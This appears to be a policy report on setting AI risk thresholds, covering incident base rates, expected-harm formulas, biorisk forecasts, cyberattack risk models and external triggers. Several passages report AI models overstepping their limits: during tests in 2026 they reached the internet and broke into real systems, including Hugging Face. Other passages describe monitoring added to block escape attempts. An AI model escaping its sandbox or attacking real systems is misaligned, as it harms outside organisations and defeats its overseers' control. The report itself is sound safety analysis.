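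Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, and believed this itself. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that ran the tests, knew about the faulty setup until the July review. So in June there were no known cases of Claude breaking into real systems during tests, although at least one had already happened.

Treating the lack of reports as a lack of incidents would have produced an upper limit that was too low. With no incidents in 141,006 runs, the rule of dividing three by the number of trials gives a limit of about 2 per 100,000 runs, but the review found about 4 per 100,000. The rule assumes that someone has checked every run, and nobody had done so until July.

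The review produced a count of incidents with a known number of trials, which is unusual. But the rate depends on whether one counts the six runs, the three organisations or the one underlying error, the faulty internet setup. The Poisson model assumes that events are independent, and the six runs weren't, because the same error made them all possible. The rate also wouldn't apply to Anthropic's customers, because the tests ran without the safeguards that normally prevent such misuse.

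The timing of the disclosures also distorts the trend. The public heard of no cases in the first half of 2026, then of four affected organisations within about two weeks in July, although the incidents began in April. The AI Incident Database has a page that shows the gap between each incident and its first published report. A developer could use such gaps to estimate how many incidents have happened but aren't yet public, as insurers do for accidents that haven't yet led to a claim. If 40% of incidents usually become public within three months, ten known cases from the last quarter suggest about 25 in all.

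This correction assumes that people will keep finding old cases at the usual pace, but a large review like Anthropic's finds several at once. Anthropic has encouraged other companies to carry out similar reviews, so the number of known incidents from spring 2026 may rise again, even if no model breaks into anything else.

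## How does a base rate enter an estimate of AI risk?

A model that helps attackers does more damage when there are more attackers to help. To put a number on this, a developer can apply Anterola and colleagues' equation for risk to a single year:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

"Expected" means the average over many years with the same conditions, so the harm in any one year may be much higher or lower.

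Suppose criminals attempt 40 major attacks a year, 5% of them succeed, and each success does $50 million of damage. Two attacks succeed in an average year, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. A developer finds that its new model would raise the success rate to 6%. This would increase expected harm by $20 million, to $120 million a year. If the developer's limit on added harm is $25 million a year, the model is acceptable.

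A year later, attempts have doubled to 80 for reasons unrelated to the model. Expected harm would be $200 million without the model and is $240 million with it. The model still raises the success rate by one percentage point, but it now adds $40 million in expected harm, which exceeds the limit.

### How much uplift a limit permits

The harm a model adds is the number of attempts, times its uplift in percentage points, times the harm per success. Setting this equal to the limit and rearranging gives:

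largest permitted uplift = limit on added harm ÷ (attempts per year × harm per success)

Under a fixed limit on added harm, the permitted uplift is inversely proportional to the number of attempts. With 40 attempts, it is $25 million ÷ (40 × $50 million), or 1.25 percentage points. With 80 attempts, it is 0.625 percentage points.

| Attempts per year | Expected harm without the model | Added by a one-point uplift | Largest permitted uplift |
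|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $50 million | $10 million | 2.5 points |
| 40 | $100 million | $20 million | 1.25 points |
| 50 | $125 million | $25 million | 1 point |
| 80 | $200 million | $40 million | 0.63 points |
| 160 | $400 million | $80 million | 0.31 points |

A developer can also express uplift as a multiplier. Raising the success rate from 5% to 6% multiplies it by 1.2, so the model adds 20% to the existing harm, whatever mix of attempts and success rates produced it. This version is often easier to use because total losses are easier to find than the number of attempts. The two versions give different answers if other tools have already raised the success rate.

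### When the rule fails

The rule assumes that the new attempts are like the old ones. Suppose the 40 extra attempts come from beginners, who succeed 1% of the time without the model and 1.2% of the time with it. The model's help to these beginners adds $4 million in expected harm to the original $20 million, and the total of $24 million is within the limit. But if the model raises their success rate from 1% to 4%, it adds $60 million, for a total of $80 million. The developer therefore needs to know how many new attackers there are, who they are, and how much the model helps them.

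The rule also fails if the model attracts the new attackers. Without the model, there would still be 40 attempts and $100 million of expected harm, while with it there are 80 attempts at a 6% success rate and $240 million of expected harm. The model accounts for the whole $140 million difference, but the rule gives only $40 million. A developer that sees attempts rise has to judge how much of the rise its own model caused.

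Harm per success can change too. If the number of attempts doubles but the new attackers choose smaller victims, so that the average damage halves to $25 million, the permitted uplift stays the same.

### Asking experts about an epidemic

Developers have very little data on biological attacks to put into the equation. One alternative is to ask people directly for the yearly probability of a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

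Experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The experts' median baseline estimate was 0.3% a year. The experts then gave new estimates on the assumption that AI models had reached various abilities by early 2026. If a model could match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median rose to 1.5%. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

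If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the expected toll would rise from 300 to 1,500 deaths a year. These are minimum figures, because epidemics that killed more people would also count.

The experts' median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, but it fell to 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. First, developers would keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. Second, major economies would require companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, these safeguards removed almost nine-tenths of the estimated increase, but a developer can't introduce the second one by itself.

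The 0.3% baseline is a judgement that history can't confirm, since ruling out a higher rate would take about 1,000 years without such an epidemic. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues had already argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that research in this area was often speculative, or limited in its methods and transparency. Asking more experts doesn't solve this if they all rely on the same weak evidence.

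*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a model with more explicit inputs, so a critic can dispute one without rejecting the rest. The model starts from a measurable change, such as a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. It then uses historical cases, expert estimates and rates of comparable events to estimate the yearly chance that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic.

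The experts in the 2025 study were also wrong about timing. Most participants thought no model would match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If the forecasts are taken literally, the median expert's estimate should then have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%. But someone who expects an ability to arrive in the 2030s may imagine it alongside other abilities that o3 didn't have. When the institute later surveyed a different group about a slightly broader event, the median estimate was still 0.3%.

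### What a laboratory trial changed

That later survey accompanied a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a stand-in virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use AI models from summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

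Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 6.6% of the internet-only group completed all three tasks, against 5.2% of the group with AI. The 77 forecasters' median predictions were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%.

The trial provides limited evidence because only about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other. A rough 95% range for the effect of AI runs from a loss of ten percentage points to a gain of seven. The trial therefore counts against the 15-point gain that the median predictions implied, but the models could still have doubled the novices' success rate. The models tested are also now more than a year old.

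By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training in biology could perform at or above expert level with AI on tasks done on a computer. If both results hold, AI had by then removed much of the knowledge barrier but little of the difficulty of handling cells and equipment.

Of the forecasters, 65 took a second survey after learning the results. The definition of an outbreak now covered those causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, including those caused by accidents such as laboratory leaks. These forecasters' median estimate for an outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, though only 26 lowered their estimates, while 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

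Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk of an outbreak if 25% of novices in a future laboratory trial succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. In the simple equation, a fivefold rise in the success rate would raise the risk fivefold. The forecasters' answer makes sense if novices cause only part of the baseline risk. For example, if a third of it came from novices and the rest from accidents and skilled attackers, multiplying the novices' share by five would produce the same increase.

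Expert disagreement is a more serious problem than the shift in the median. In the first survey, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times higher. A developer with a tolerance of 0.5% a year would release a model on the first group's estimate and withhold it on the second's. Parry and colleagues take the much narrower range in the second survey as a sign of growing consensus. But the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

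### Building a cyberattack from its steps

There is much more data on cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine risk models developed at SaferAI, covering attacks that range from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

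They first estimate the risk from attackers who have no useful help from AI. For a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, they start with 700 "affiliates", which are gangs or individuals that use another group's ransomware in return for a share of the ransom. They assume that 200 of these are teams of about ten professionals. Of those teams, 40% attack companies of the right size. Of the teams that do, 40% both encrypt and steal data, and 29% of that group break in through a software vulnerability. This leaves about ten teams, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

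The team used three calculations to estimate how many attacks each group attempts in a year. The staff time needed for each attack suggests at most 150, past successes suggest 350, and the number of ransoms a group would need to keep going suggests 400. The team settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

For the chance of success, Murray and colleagues use MITRE ATT&CK, a public framework that sorts what hackers do into 14 "tactics". They leave out tactics that the attack can succeed without, and treat preparation as certain to succeed. These are their baseline values for the steps from breaking in to getting the data out:

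| Step | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Map the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Reach other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collect valuable data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keep control from outside | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Send the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |

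Multiplying the most likely values gives about 8%. With ten groups each making 200 attempts a year, roughly 160 attacks would get this far. The attackers must then encrypt the company's files and persuade it to pay, and the team assumes that about 30% of technically successful attacks bring in a ransom.

These numbers are based on limited data. Estimates of the share of ransomware attacks that involve data theft range from 30% to 96%, partly because sources count different things. The team used a figure of about 40% for attacks with a second form of extortion because it was the easiest to apply. To estimate 350 attempts, the team also assumed a success rate of about 10%. At 5%, the same number of successes would imply 700 attempts, so the estimates of attempts and success rate aren't independent.

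The numbers also go out of date. LockBit, once the most active ransomware service, brought in an average of about $53,000 per attack in the United States between 2020 and 2023. Average payouts to its affiliates were about $30,000 in 2024, when police disrupted the service, and about $5,000 in 2025. Murray and colleagues accept that they will need to keep updating and replacing their models. Because the data are thin, they put a range around every value and have a cybersecurity expert review each baseline.

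### Adding AI to the baseline

The team used two benchmarks to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench is the set of hacking challenges in the earlier threshold example, and BountyBench contains 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. The team picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. Experts then estimated, for example, how many groups would attack if criminals had a model that could solve every task up to a given level. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

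The team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to join a two-round Delphi survey, and nine took part. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about the chance of success at each step. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline value, so the expert may have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

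The ransomware model required 50 estimates from each expert, so the human panel covered only that one. For the others, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware model, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success were within 6% of the humans' on average. But their estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were often lower, by up to 70%, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

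A computer combined the estimates by repeatedly drawing random values from the experts' ranges. It took all the values in each draw from the same expert, so that if an expert was pessimistic about two factors, those pessimistic estimates stayed together.

With the best models of autumn 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for the amateur's invoice fraud, because AI could already research victims and write personalised emails. AI didn't consistently help beginners more than experts, or the reverse. A developer therefore can't assume that less skilled attackers gain more or less than others, which makes it hard to correct the rule for permitted uplift when new attackers arrive.

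Expected damage was much higher still for a model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Claude Mythos Preview has a perfect score on Cybench, so the upper estimate now applies for that benchmark.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off some of the high values that raise an average. Part of the fall therefore came from how Claude expressed its uncertainty, and a developer shouldn't treat that part as evidence that its model is safe.

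### When one step depends on another

Multiplying the chances of each step gives the wrong answer if the steps are related and the estimates don't account for this. Suppose an attack has two steps and half of all attackers can manage each. Multiplying gives a quarter who can manage both, which is right if the steps are unrelated, but if the same skilled half can manage each step, then half of all attackers succeed, twice the estimate.

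Murray and colleagues handle this by asking for the chance of each step given that the attacker has completed the one before. In the example, the chance of the second step would be 100%, and the product would be correct. They represent these links in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which probabilities depend on which. Jackson and colleagues see this as an advantage over simpler models of cyber risk, which often treat the factors as unrelated. They also warn that large networks are hard to compute and need many estimates that experts struggle to make accurately.

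Even the conditional estimates count each step only as a success or a failure. They leave out mixed results, such as an attacker breaking in but setting off an alarm that makes every later step harder.

The risk model also leaves out the possibility that companies respond to AI-assisted attacks by installing better defences, which could push success rates below the estimates. The team justifies this omission by arguing that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders. It also assumes that attackers have full access to the AI model's abilities, because people can still get round the safeguards of leading models. Safeguards could be added to the equation as another factor. In the example with 80 attempts, safeguards that stopped half the attackers from using the AI model would cut the added harm from $40 million to $20 million, back within the limit.

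### How precise are the numbers?

Critics of quantitative estimates worry that a figure such as $20 million looks far more certain than it is. In SaferAI's ransomware model, for example, the ranges run from one group making 75 attempts a year to 40 groups making 500 each, or 20,000 in all. Both extremes are unlikely, but a single figure of 2,000 hides how uncertain the estimate is.

Averages can also hide the most serious outcomes. In the worked example, the average harm per successful attack was $50 million. That could mean that 99 successful attacks in 100 cost $10 million each and one costs $4 billion. With two successes a year, a typical year's losses would be $20 million, and there would be about a 2% chance each year of the $4 billion attack. A developer that estimated average harm from a few typical years would get $10 million per success, about a fifth of the true average. Murray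 and colleagues acknowledge that experts find such extremes hard to estimate, and suggest modelling them separately.

They advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions for now. They argue that the numbers are still worth publishing because they let experts find exactly where they disagree, which a label such as "moderate risk" does not. They also think the results can help compare risks, and point out that nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop reliable methods. Jackson and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, agree that there is still no consensus on how best to model AI risk. One method they describe gives broad bands of risk instead of single probabilities and requires assessors to record their assumptions.

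Campos and colleagues make a stronger argument for using numbers. A developer that chooses safeguards without stating a risk tolerance has still accepted some risk, but outsiders can't see how much.

A developer can reduce the problem of false precision by checking whether its decision changes across the plausible range of attempts. In the worked example, the model reaches the $25 million limit at 50 attempts a year. If the developer believes there are between 30 and 45 attempts, the model is within the limit, and a more exact count wouldn't change the decision. If the range is 30 to 120, the added harm could be from $15 million to $60 million, and the developer can't say whether the model is within the limit.

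## How should an outside signal move a threshold?

In the worked example, the model reaches its developer's limit of $25 million a year in added harm when criminals attempt 50 major attacks a year. If attempts pass 50, the developer can test its models more often, move its alert threshold, change its capability threshold, or require stronger safeguards at the same capability threshold. These responses solve different problems. For instance, more frequent tests would show sooner how good the next model is at hacking, but they wouldn't stop anyone from using the current one to attack a hospital.

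### Matching the response to the signal

If AI progress speeds up, a model can go from safe to dangerous between two tests. The developer should then test more often or lower its alert threshold. It can leave the capability threshold alone, because the dangerous level of ability hasn't changed.

A developer should change its capability threshold when it learns that a given ability lets people do more, or less, than it had assumed. If experts set a biology threshold at a test score of 60%, and a laboratory trial then shows that novices can make a virus with help from a model that scores 45%, the threshold was too high. A trial in which AI barely helps is a reason to consider raising a threshold, though Active Site's trial is a weak reason because so few people in either group succeeded.

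If there are more attackers, or they get better at evading safeguards, the most direct response is to strengthen the safeguards. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, separates the question of whether a model could enable extreme harm without safeguards from the question of whether its safeguards are good enough for release. Either change in attackers mainly affects the answer to the second question.

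A rise in attempts can also affect weaker models. When attempts double from 40 to 80 a year, the largest permitted uplift falls from 1.25 percentage points to about 0.63, so a model with an uplift of one point now needs safeguards that it didn't need before. Strengthening the safeguards required at the old threshold wouldn't help, because this model hasn't reached it. But lowering the threshold adds no protection for models already above it, so a developer with models on both sides of the old threshold needs both responses.

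| Signal | Main response |
|---|---|
| The best models improve faster than expected | Test more often or lower the alert threshold |
| Safeguards take longer to build than planned | Lower the alert threshold |
| A new tool makes a weaker model dangerous | Lower the capability threshold |
| Attempted attacks double | Stronger safeguards, and possibly a lower capability threshold |
| Someone publishes a reliable way round the safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
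| Hospitals patch their software much faster for two years | Consider raising the capability threshold |

Campos and colleagues argue that developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks, so in practice they will mostly have to limit capabilities instead. But developers can sometimes change safeguards without moving a threshold. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind raised the security it recommends for its critical levels in weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, to protect models better against insiders and non-state attackers. The company doesn't attribute the change to any particular outside event.

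### How large should the safety buffer be?

Google DeepMind's framework lets it test more often or move its alert thresholds when progress makes the safety buffer too small, but gives no formula for the right size. A simple one is:

smallest adequate buffer = growth per month × (months between tests + months to build safeguards)

The formula covers the worst case, in which a model scores just below the alert threshold on the day of a test. If tests run every three months, the developer doesn't find out that its models have passed the threshold until three months later. If safeguards then take four months to build, capability has grown for seven months by the time they are ready. The buffer must be at least 8.75 points if capability grows by 1.25 points a month, and at least 14 if it grows by 2.

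In the Cybench example, the alert threshold is 50% and the capability threshold is 60%. That ten-point buffer is large enough at the slower rate but not at the faster one. The developer could lower its alert threshold to 46% or cut the seven months to five.

| Growth per month | Time between tests | Time to build safeguards | Smallest buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 points | 3 months | 4 months | 8.75 points |
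| 2 points | 3 months | 4 months | 14 points |
| 2 points | 1 month | 4 months | 10 points |
| 2 points | 3 months | 2 months | 10 points |
| 2 points | 1 month | 6 months | 14 points |

More frequent tests can't always solve the problem. If safeguards take six months to build and capability grows at the faster rate, it will rise 12 points in that time, so a 10-point buffer would be too small even with daily tests.

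Google DeepMind defines its alert thresholds more narrowly. They are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, so they account for the time between tests but not the time needed to build safeguards. With three months between tests and growth of 1.25 points a month, that definition would require a buffer of only 3.75 points. The company plans its response once a model reaches the alert threshold, but it may wait to choose specific safeguards until a model reaches the critical level, so that they address the threats at that time. If the company also waited until then to build them, they wouldn't be ready in time, however large the buffer.

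The framework also lets Google DeepMind raise the alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This makes sense when a test turns out to be easier than the real task. The danger is that a company could raise the threshold every time a new model reached it. In the Cybench example, raising the alert threshold from 50% to 55% would leave a buffer of five points, or four months of growth at the slower rate. A developer should have to show that the smaller buffer still covers its testing and building time.

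The formula assumes that test scores rise steadily, but they rarely do. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, the same gain in ability raises a score most when the score is near 50%. A score that rises by 1.25 points a month around 20% will rise by almost 2 points a month around 50%, even if the pace of progress stays the same. A developer that measured growth early would therefore choose a buffer of 8.75 points when it needed nearly 14. The developer should also add a margin for error in the test. No reasonable buffer can absorb a 20-point jump from one model to the next, so developers need to test new models during training as well.

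### A complete trigger

An external indicator needs a level and a required response, and no company has yet published one with both. The trigger below is an invented example for ransomware attacks on hospitals. As in the earlier example, attempts start at ten a quarter and the model exceeds the limit at 12.5.

| Part of the trigger | Rule |
|---|---|
| Signal | Attempted major ransomware attacks on hospitals per quarter, successful or not, with or without AI |
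| Source | A fixed group of insurers and security companies, under contract, using one written definition |
| Level | 13 attempts for a review, 16 for action |
| Time allowed | 15 days to deliver the count, then 30 days to put the safeguard in place |
| Required safeguard | Outside testers posing as ransomware gangs get useful help from the model in at most 40% of tries |
| If the developer misses the deadline | Only vetted users can get help with hacking until the safeguard meets its target |
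| Who decides | The manager responsible for cyber risk must act, and only the board's risk committee can grant an exception, in writing |

The signal includes attacks carried out without AI because investigators often can't tell whether criminals used AI, and because anyone who attacks hospitals might use the model. The group of sources stays the same so that better coverage doesn't look like a rise in attacks.

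The 40% target is the key control indicator (KCI). If real gangs do no better than the testers, meeting it would cut the added harm at 80 attempts a year from $40 million to $16 million. The model would then stay within the limit up to 125 attempts a year, or about 31 a quarter. Beyond that, the developer would need a stronger safeguard. Real gangs may be more persistent than testers, so an actual target should probably be lower.

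Thirty days is much less than the four months it takes to build a safeguard in the buffer example, so the developer would have to build and test this one before it knew whether it would need it. That costs money, but otherwise the count would come in late and attackers would then have the model's full help for most of six months.

The division of roles follows Campos and colleagues, who want a named senior manager to be responsible for each risk and a separate chief risk officer to challenge that manager's decisions. In this example, the chief risk officer's staff would check the count. Some companies already have suitable committees. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI planned to take its findings to its Safety Advisory Group and its Safety and Security Committee. A written trigger would give such committees a specific decision to make and a deadline for making it.

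### False alarms, delay and gaming

The number of attempted attacks varies by chance. If the average stays at ten a quarter and attempts occur independently, counts of 13 or more will occur in 21% of quarters, and at least once in 61% of years. A developer that tightened its safeguards whenever it counted 13 or more would therefore do so in most years, even though the average had not risen. Counts of 16 or more will occur in only 5% of quarters, and at least once in 18% of years.

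The higher level delays detection only slightly when the rise is large. If attempts double to 20 a quarter, there is an 84% chance that the count reaches 16 in the first quarter and a 98% chance that it does so in at least one of the first two. If the developer misses the rise for one quarter, the model adds $10 million in expected harm, instead of $4 million with the safeguard, so the delay costs $6 million. The developer can compare that with the cost of a false alarm. For a risk such as an epidemic, delay could do enormous harm, so the developer should accept many more false alarms.

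The developer also needs a rule for alarms that it thinks are false. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes such a rule for its internal monitoring. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An outside trigger could work the same way with a longer deadline. If the count reached 16 attempts, the developer would have to act unless it showed within 15 days that the count was wrong, for example because two insurers had reported the same attack.

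Some signals also arrive late. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September but covers intrusions between April and July. A trigger based on the entry's date would count an April intrusion in the wrong quarter. The developer should record when each event happened and revise old counts as new cases emerge. A revised count that reaches 16 should create the same duty to act.

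People who supply the signal may want it to be high or low. Security companies benefit from alarming figures because they sell protection, while the developer that pays them benefits from reassuring ones. An independent auditor could check a sample of cases for this bias. The developer could also skew the signal by changing what counts as a "major" attack. To limit this, it could fix the definition for a year at a time and, after a change, report figures under the old and new definitions side by side.

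### Should thresholds tighten more easily than they relax?

There is a good case for making thresholds harder to relax than to tighten. A developer can later remove a safeguard it didn't need, but it can't undo an epidemic that a missing safeguard might have prevented. The Frontier Model Forum lists sudden or irreversible harm among the features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework, since developers may not have time to respond once it begins. Commercial pressure also favours looser safeguards, so even if a rule treated both directions equally, developers would probably relax thresholds more readily than they tightened them.

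But a threshold that can only tighten also has problems. In the hospital example, the chance of a false alarm is 18% a year. Over five years, the developer would have a 63% chance of tightening its safeguards at least once without any real increase in attacks. The tighter safeguards might also hinder hospitals' own security staff. Managers who know they can never reverse a decision may be reluctant to make it, or to agree to the trigger in the first place.

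A reasonable compromise is to act after one quarter with 16 or more attempts, and to relax only after four quarters in a row with 12 or fewer, with the approval of the board's risk committee. If the true rate were still 15 a quarter, which is over the limit, four such quarters in a row would occur only about 0.5% of the time. If it had returned to ten, the chance would be 39%, so the developer might keep an unnecessary safeguard for several years. I would accept that delay for severe harms, but it shows why the developer also needs to write down the conditions for relaxing.

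### Nuclear security: describing the attacker

Nuclear regulators have long had to set safeguards according to what attackers can do. A design basis threat is a government's description of the attackers that a nuclear site must withstand, including their number, weapons and vehicles, and whether an insider helps them. Officials base it on intelligence, keep much of the detail secret and review it periodically. The site's operator then plans its fences, guards and alarms to match. In the United States, mock attackers test each nuclear power plant at least once every three years.

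In February 1993, an intruder drove a car through the gate of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and terrorists exploded a truck bomb under the World Trade Center in New York. In August 1994, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission added vehicle bombs to the threat that nuclear power plants had to withstand. The plants hadn't changed, and the bombing hadn't involved a nuclear site, so the Commission was responding to an outside signal, though it took about 18 months.

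A later revision shows how the method can go wrong. After the attacks of September 2001, the Commission's staff drafted a more demanding description, then removed some weapons from it when the industry objected. In 2006, the US Government Accountability Office criticised the removals because they made it appear that the Commission had considered what companies thought they could reasonably defend against, not just what terrorists might do. An AI developer has the same conflict of interest when it writes its own description of attackers without a regulator.

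The comparison works best for model theft, where the EU's Code of Practice already describes a minimum attacker to defend against. It works less well for misuse. A power plant's guards protect one place against a small group, while a chatbot's safeguards must deal with anyone who can open an account and try thousands of times. An AI model can also make its attackers more capable, unlike a power plant. And governments can use intelligence services to learn about threats, whereas a developer mostly relies on its own logs and the news.

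### Banking: a buffer that follows the economy

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses. In 2010 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer. This is extra capital that national regulators can require when lending across the economy grows too fast. Even a cautious bank must hold it, because a credit boom makes every bank's loans riskier.

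The main signal is the credit gap. Regulators take total lending to households and companies as a percentage of the country's economic output, and subtract its long-term trend. Under the Committee's guide, the extra capital is zero if the gap is 2 percentage points or less, and 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets if the gap is 10 points or more. In between, it is:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

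A gap of 6 points therefore gives a buffer of 1.25%. Regulators can depart from the guide but are expected to explain their decisions. Banks usually get up to a year to comply with an increase, while a cut takes effect immediately.

That year can be too long. In December 2019, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee announced that the UK's buffer would rise from 1% to 2% a year later. In March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, it cut the buffer to zero so that banks could keep lending, and the increase never took effect. The committee had also set the buffer well above the guide, which was zero because British lending was still below a trend inflated by the boom before 2008. As with an old base rate, unusual past years distorted the formula's comparison with the present.

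Banks build up their capital buffers in good times to use when losses arrive, so regulators cut the requirement quickly in a crisis. But a developer that loosened its safeguards when attacks surged would make the surge worse. A year's notice would also be too long for developers, because a model improving by 2 points a month would gain 24 points in that time. Bank regulators have decades of official lending data, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted attacks.

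Still, a banking regulator can bind competing firms, which a company's own framework can't do. The regulator applies the buffer to all the banks it supervises, and other countries' regulators generally apply it to their own banks' loans in the regulator's country. A bank therefore loses little business to competitors by complying, whereas an AI developer that tightens its safeguards alone may lose customers.

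### Fixed rules or expert judgement?

Supporters of fixed rules argue that a developer should decide how to respond before a lucrative release depends on the decision. Outsiders can check whether 16 attacks happened and whether the company acted within 30 days, but not whether a committee's "holistic" assessment was honest. A rule also saves time because the developer doesn't have to debate what the number means after receiving it.

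Supporters of judgement reply that the number may not mean much. If one gang carries out eight of the 16 attempts in a single campaign, the attempts aren't independent, so the calculation of false alarms no longer holds. Rules also cover only dangers that someone has foreseen. A trigger based on hospital ransomware would not have gone off when AI models broke out of their tests in 2026. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, because the science is still developing.

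Both arguments are sound, and they apply to different errors. The Bank of England's committee used its judgement to demand more than the formula indicated, while the nuclear regulator's staff at least appeared to use theirs to demand less. A developer could therefore treat the rule as a minimum. Its experts could tighten safeguards whenever they saw reason to, but would need a written exception from the board's risk committee to do less than the rule required.

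### What companies did after the 2026 test incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to review its own test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The announcement led less directly to a halt in testing. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began, after finding runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions, which might have gone undetected for much longer without OpenAI's disclosure.

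The search was quick, but Anthropic later reported that it had missed a set of test transcripts. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. They included a fourth incident, from January, so a count of incidents in the first quarter of 2026 based on the July results would have been zero. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other cases as serious.

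Anthropic responded by strengthening its safeguards. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Before restarting its internal tests, it added a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now keep their test environments off the internet by default, check this before every evaluation, tell the model which targets are off limits and monitor it in real time. Anthropic doesn't announce a change to any capability threshold.

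OpenAI was responding mainly to evidence about its own models. In its August post, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its unreleased Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

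OpenAI also introduced monitoring requirements that work much like a capability threshold. They cover all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. For Astra, they cover any use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. But it announced these requirements in a blog post, and said only that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to bring such safeguards together. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) refers to this planned revision.

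In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI was applying an existing threshold. The next revision OpenAI published, in October, was to its Model Spec, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes as a guide to how its models should behave. The Model Spec doesn't set how capable a model must be to need stronger safeguards.

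The incidents led to a search, several pauses and stronger safeguards, but neither company announced a new capability threshold or a rule for responding to another company's disclosure. Other developers are free to ignore Anthropic's call for similar reviews. Under the EU's Code, a signatory may have to reassess its framework after a serious incident with a similar model, but it could do that without searching its own test records.

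## Should a developer relax its safeguards when others are already less safe?

Suppose a company releases a model that is very good at hacking and does little to stop criminals from using it. Another developer could conclude that the world has become more dangerous and strengthen its own safeguards. It could also relax them, reasoning that they no longer achieve much because criminals can use the other model. Several companies' frameworks allow the second response.

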